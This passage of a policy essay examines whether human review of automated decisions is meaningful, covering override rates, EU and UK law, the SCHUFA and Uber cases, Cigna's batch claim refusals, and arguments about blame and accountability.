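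A competent reviewer needs enough confidence to disagree with a score. In another Dutch example, an interviewer thinks that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant's letter a nine. The interviewer may defer because a precise score looks easier to defend than an impression. Having reviewers write down their reasons might help, provided that "agreed with the system" doesn't count as a reason. A log with only a name and a time doesn't show whether the reviewer considered the case.

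The ICO found many of these failures when it looked at recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their managers made the decisions. In one case study, the software rated applicants red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score but concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the red applicants had received solely automated rejections, even though a person had clicked "reject" for each one. The manager's decisions about the green applicants could well have been genuine, so an organisation has to check human involvement separately for each outcome.

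### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of the AI's provisional decisions that the reviewer changes. It is cheap to collect and hard to interpret. Suppose that three reviewers each handle 1,000 cases:

| Reviewer | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good AI | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Inattentive, with a poor AI | 100 | 9 | 0 | 0.9% |
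| Overrules at random, with a poor AI | 100 | 1 | 8 | 0.9% |

The first reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the second 9% and the third 1%, yet all three have the same override rate. A diligent person checking an accurate system should have a low rate. A high rate doesn't prove diligence, because people in the face-matching experiments often overruled the system when it was right.

Planted errors, like the test cases for reviewers described earlier, can separate the three. The organisation has to remove them before they affect anybody. It also needs quite a lot of them, because a reviewer who corrects 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from 68% to 99%, while correcting 180 out of 200 narrows the range to about 85–94%. Some of the errors should be wrong refusals and others wrong approvals, because the recruitment manager above would have done well on one kind and badly on the other.

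An organisation can also test whether the AI's answer influences reviewers by having them decide a few cases without seeing it, then comparing those decisions with the ones made after seeing it. If reviewers disagree with the AI on 15% of blind cases and 1% of ordinary ones, the AI's answer is clearly swaying them, though it could be swaying them towards the truth. Review time can only identify reviews that were too short. Two seconds isn't enough to read a medical file, but a reviewer who takes two minutes could have been looking at something else.

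The ICO's 2019 advice was concerned with reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they assessed the case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators will probably be tempted to use checklists, which can confirm that an override button exists, but it takes an experiment to find out whether anyone uses it well.

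### The rules and their status

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | No solely automated decision with serious effects, with three exceptions | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee and override high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | Safeguards where a serious decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Applies since February 2026 |
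| California's SB 1120 | A clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | Applies since January 2025 |
| Medicare's WISeR programme | A clinician decides before the contractor recommends non-payment | Began in January 2026 in six states |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

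The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

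The court disagreed. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already an automated decision, whatever the bank does next. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it would not count as having made a decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not have the information.

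Under this judgment, an AI's provisional answer can be the legal decision even when a person formally makes a later one. The judgment's reach is uncertain. It concerned two separate companies, and the gap that worried the court is smaller when one hospital or insurer both runs the software and employs the reviewer. The phrase "almost all cases" also has the same weakness as the override rate, because a very accurate score would determine almost every outcome even if the bank's staff examined each application carefully.

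The largest recent penalty was against Uber. The Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the regulator holds that human review counts only if it is effective and can change the outcome.

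Uber has appealed. According to a news report carried by Euronext, it denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The company and the regulator disagree about whether people reviewed certain decisions at all, which good records should settle.

### Article 14 and the two-person check

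*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a system that closes most cases by itself could comply.

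Remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, is the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to passport gates, which only verify that travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are surely among the technology's main uses.

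If two people erred independently, at rates like those of the volunteers in the study by Edakoth's team, they would both accept about 4% of the most convincing false matches, compared with 21% for one person. However, they would both confirm only 44% of true matches. A face that fools one person often fools another, so the actual rate of false matches accepted by both would be higher than 4%. The Act's explanatory text, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, lets the system's operator be one of the two. Article 14 requires them to confirm the match "separately", but does not specify whether the second person may know what the first decided.

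These requirements do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment and migration among the fields affected. For high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

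Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before the December 2027 date must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that buys its software in 2027 and does not substantially modify it could therefore use it for years without complying with Article 14.

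### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics. The new rules apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

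In most cases, an organisation can now either involve a person properly or let the software decide and give people information, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. This seems better than the old rule in one respect, because an employer who admits that software rejects applicants has less reason to pay someone to approve the rejections without reviewing them.

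The law's exact wording affects one-way deferral, in which software may decide in a person's favour but must pass possible refusals to a human. The general British test covers decisions with any legal or similarly significant effect, so even an automatic approval can require safeguards. The law enforcement test covers only adverse effects. The Act requires much less human involvement for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

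EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that the rules leave a loophole that lets software make every meaningful decision while a human only presses a button. The ICO's draft would treat such a decision as solely automated, so the loophole depends more on whether anyone discovers that the reviewer was only pressing a button than on the wording of the rules.

Organisations also lack settled guidance. The ICO's draft guidance was not final in mid-August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), which gives 2027 as the expected date for a statutory code. Courts will have to take that code into account. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

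### Refusals by American health insurers

American health insurance is a clear example of one-way deferral. Insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and they can use software to sort the claims. The software can approve a claim on its own, since the patient has no reason to complain, but a clinician has to decide any claim the software would refuse.

Suppose an insurer's software approves 9,000 of 10,000 claims and flags the other 1,000 for a clinician to decide, though 300 of those deserve approval. A clinician who corrects 90% of these mistakes leaves 30 patients wrongly refused, while one who refuses every flagged claim leaves 300. In both cases, the insurer can truthfully say that a clinician decided every refusal.

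In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match a list of acceptable reasons for the test or procedure. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to company records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to submit a batch of 50.

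At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 30 doctors over those two months. Deferral saved time here almost entirely by leaving out the human judgement.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It has said that PxDx is simple sorting software for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, that it uses no AI, and that it helps to pay doctors faster. Cigna also points out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care as a result. A patient may still have to pay the bill, however. The figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, and perhaps most were right, but they make it very hard to believe that the doctors considered each patient's circumstances.

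California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI, algorithm or other software tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers "other software tool" as well as AI, an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI.

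A doctor who never opens the file could not meet that standard. But the law sets no minimum review time, so enforcement depends on inspectors looking at timings and records. The law also doesn't cover traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, or employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) experiment began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other tools to check requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Software may support an approval, but an appropriately licensed clinician must make any decision against payment. A doctor can resubmit a rejected request with more evidence.

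The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves by not paying for inappropriate care. Medicare audits them and can penalise wrongful refusals, but the payment still gives them a reason to refuse more and to spend little time on each refusal. The Dutch regulator's document gives an example of this problem, in which an insurance intermediary tells its algorithm designers and human reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Those reviewers may have every formal power on the ICO's list without being free to use it. To test for this, Medicare could plant requests that plainly deserve approval among those the software has flagged, and publish how many each company's clinicians approve.

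### Blame without control

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The policies depend on people spotting an algorithm's mistakes, but he found that people mostly cannot do so reliably. If so, the human check makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and lets officials and vendors blame the reviewer when the system fails.

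Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the second problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Selective deferral can create the same situation on a small scale by giving people only the cases that are hard for the software.

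Green's first claim fits the face-matching experiments described earlier. Evidence for the blame-shifting is thinner. Elish's cases, a handful of famous accidents, show how it can happen but not how common it is. People close to the work share the worry. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that several respondents to the regulator's consultation on its guidance warned against making individual reviewers answer for errors caused by wider organisational choices.

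Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. His proposal does not call for removing people from the process, but it puts the burden on whoever chooses the software, the threshold and the caseload. Data-protection law already does this in part. Arnold & Porter stress that a British organisation remains responsible for its decisions even when it buys the AI from a supplier, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than the staff who ran its software.

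### Reasons to keep a human decision

One reason to require a human decision is that people can contest a decision more easily if a person has to hear their objection. Appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, suggest how much this can matter. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

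So appeals changed nearly one refusal in ten. The figures don't show that four-fifths of all refusals were mistakes, because people presumably appeal when they have a strong case and may add evidence that the insurer had not seen. The refusals also came from every kind of process, with and without AI. The figures support having a good appeals system, which does not require a person to make the first decision. But appeals can only correct the refusals that people challenge, and nearly nine in ten went unchallenged.

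A human decision-maker may also notice circumstances that no designer foresaw. The Dutch document, drawing on work by the computer scientist Reuben Binns, describes a division of labour between algorithms, which reflect general patterns, and people, who attend to the individual case. An algorithm may treat an enormous payment as a sign of fraud when a person would notice a misplaced comma. It may also misinterpret a blank address field when the address is secret to protect the resident.

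Some good field evidence supports this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike most participants in the face-matching experiments, they had other information, in this case about the families, which is probably why they did better.

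Finally, a human decision gives the affected person someone identifiable to question. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested part of this idea in a laboratory task. Participants made fewer errors of over-reliance on automation when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can therefore make people check more carefully, at least when they have the time and information to do so.

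A Cigna doctor had 1.2 seconds per claim. Naming that doctor on a refusal would identify somebody to blame, but the patient would learn more from the name of the manager who set the pace.
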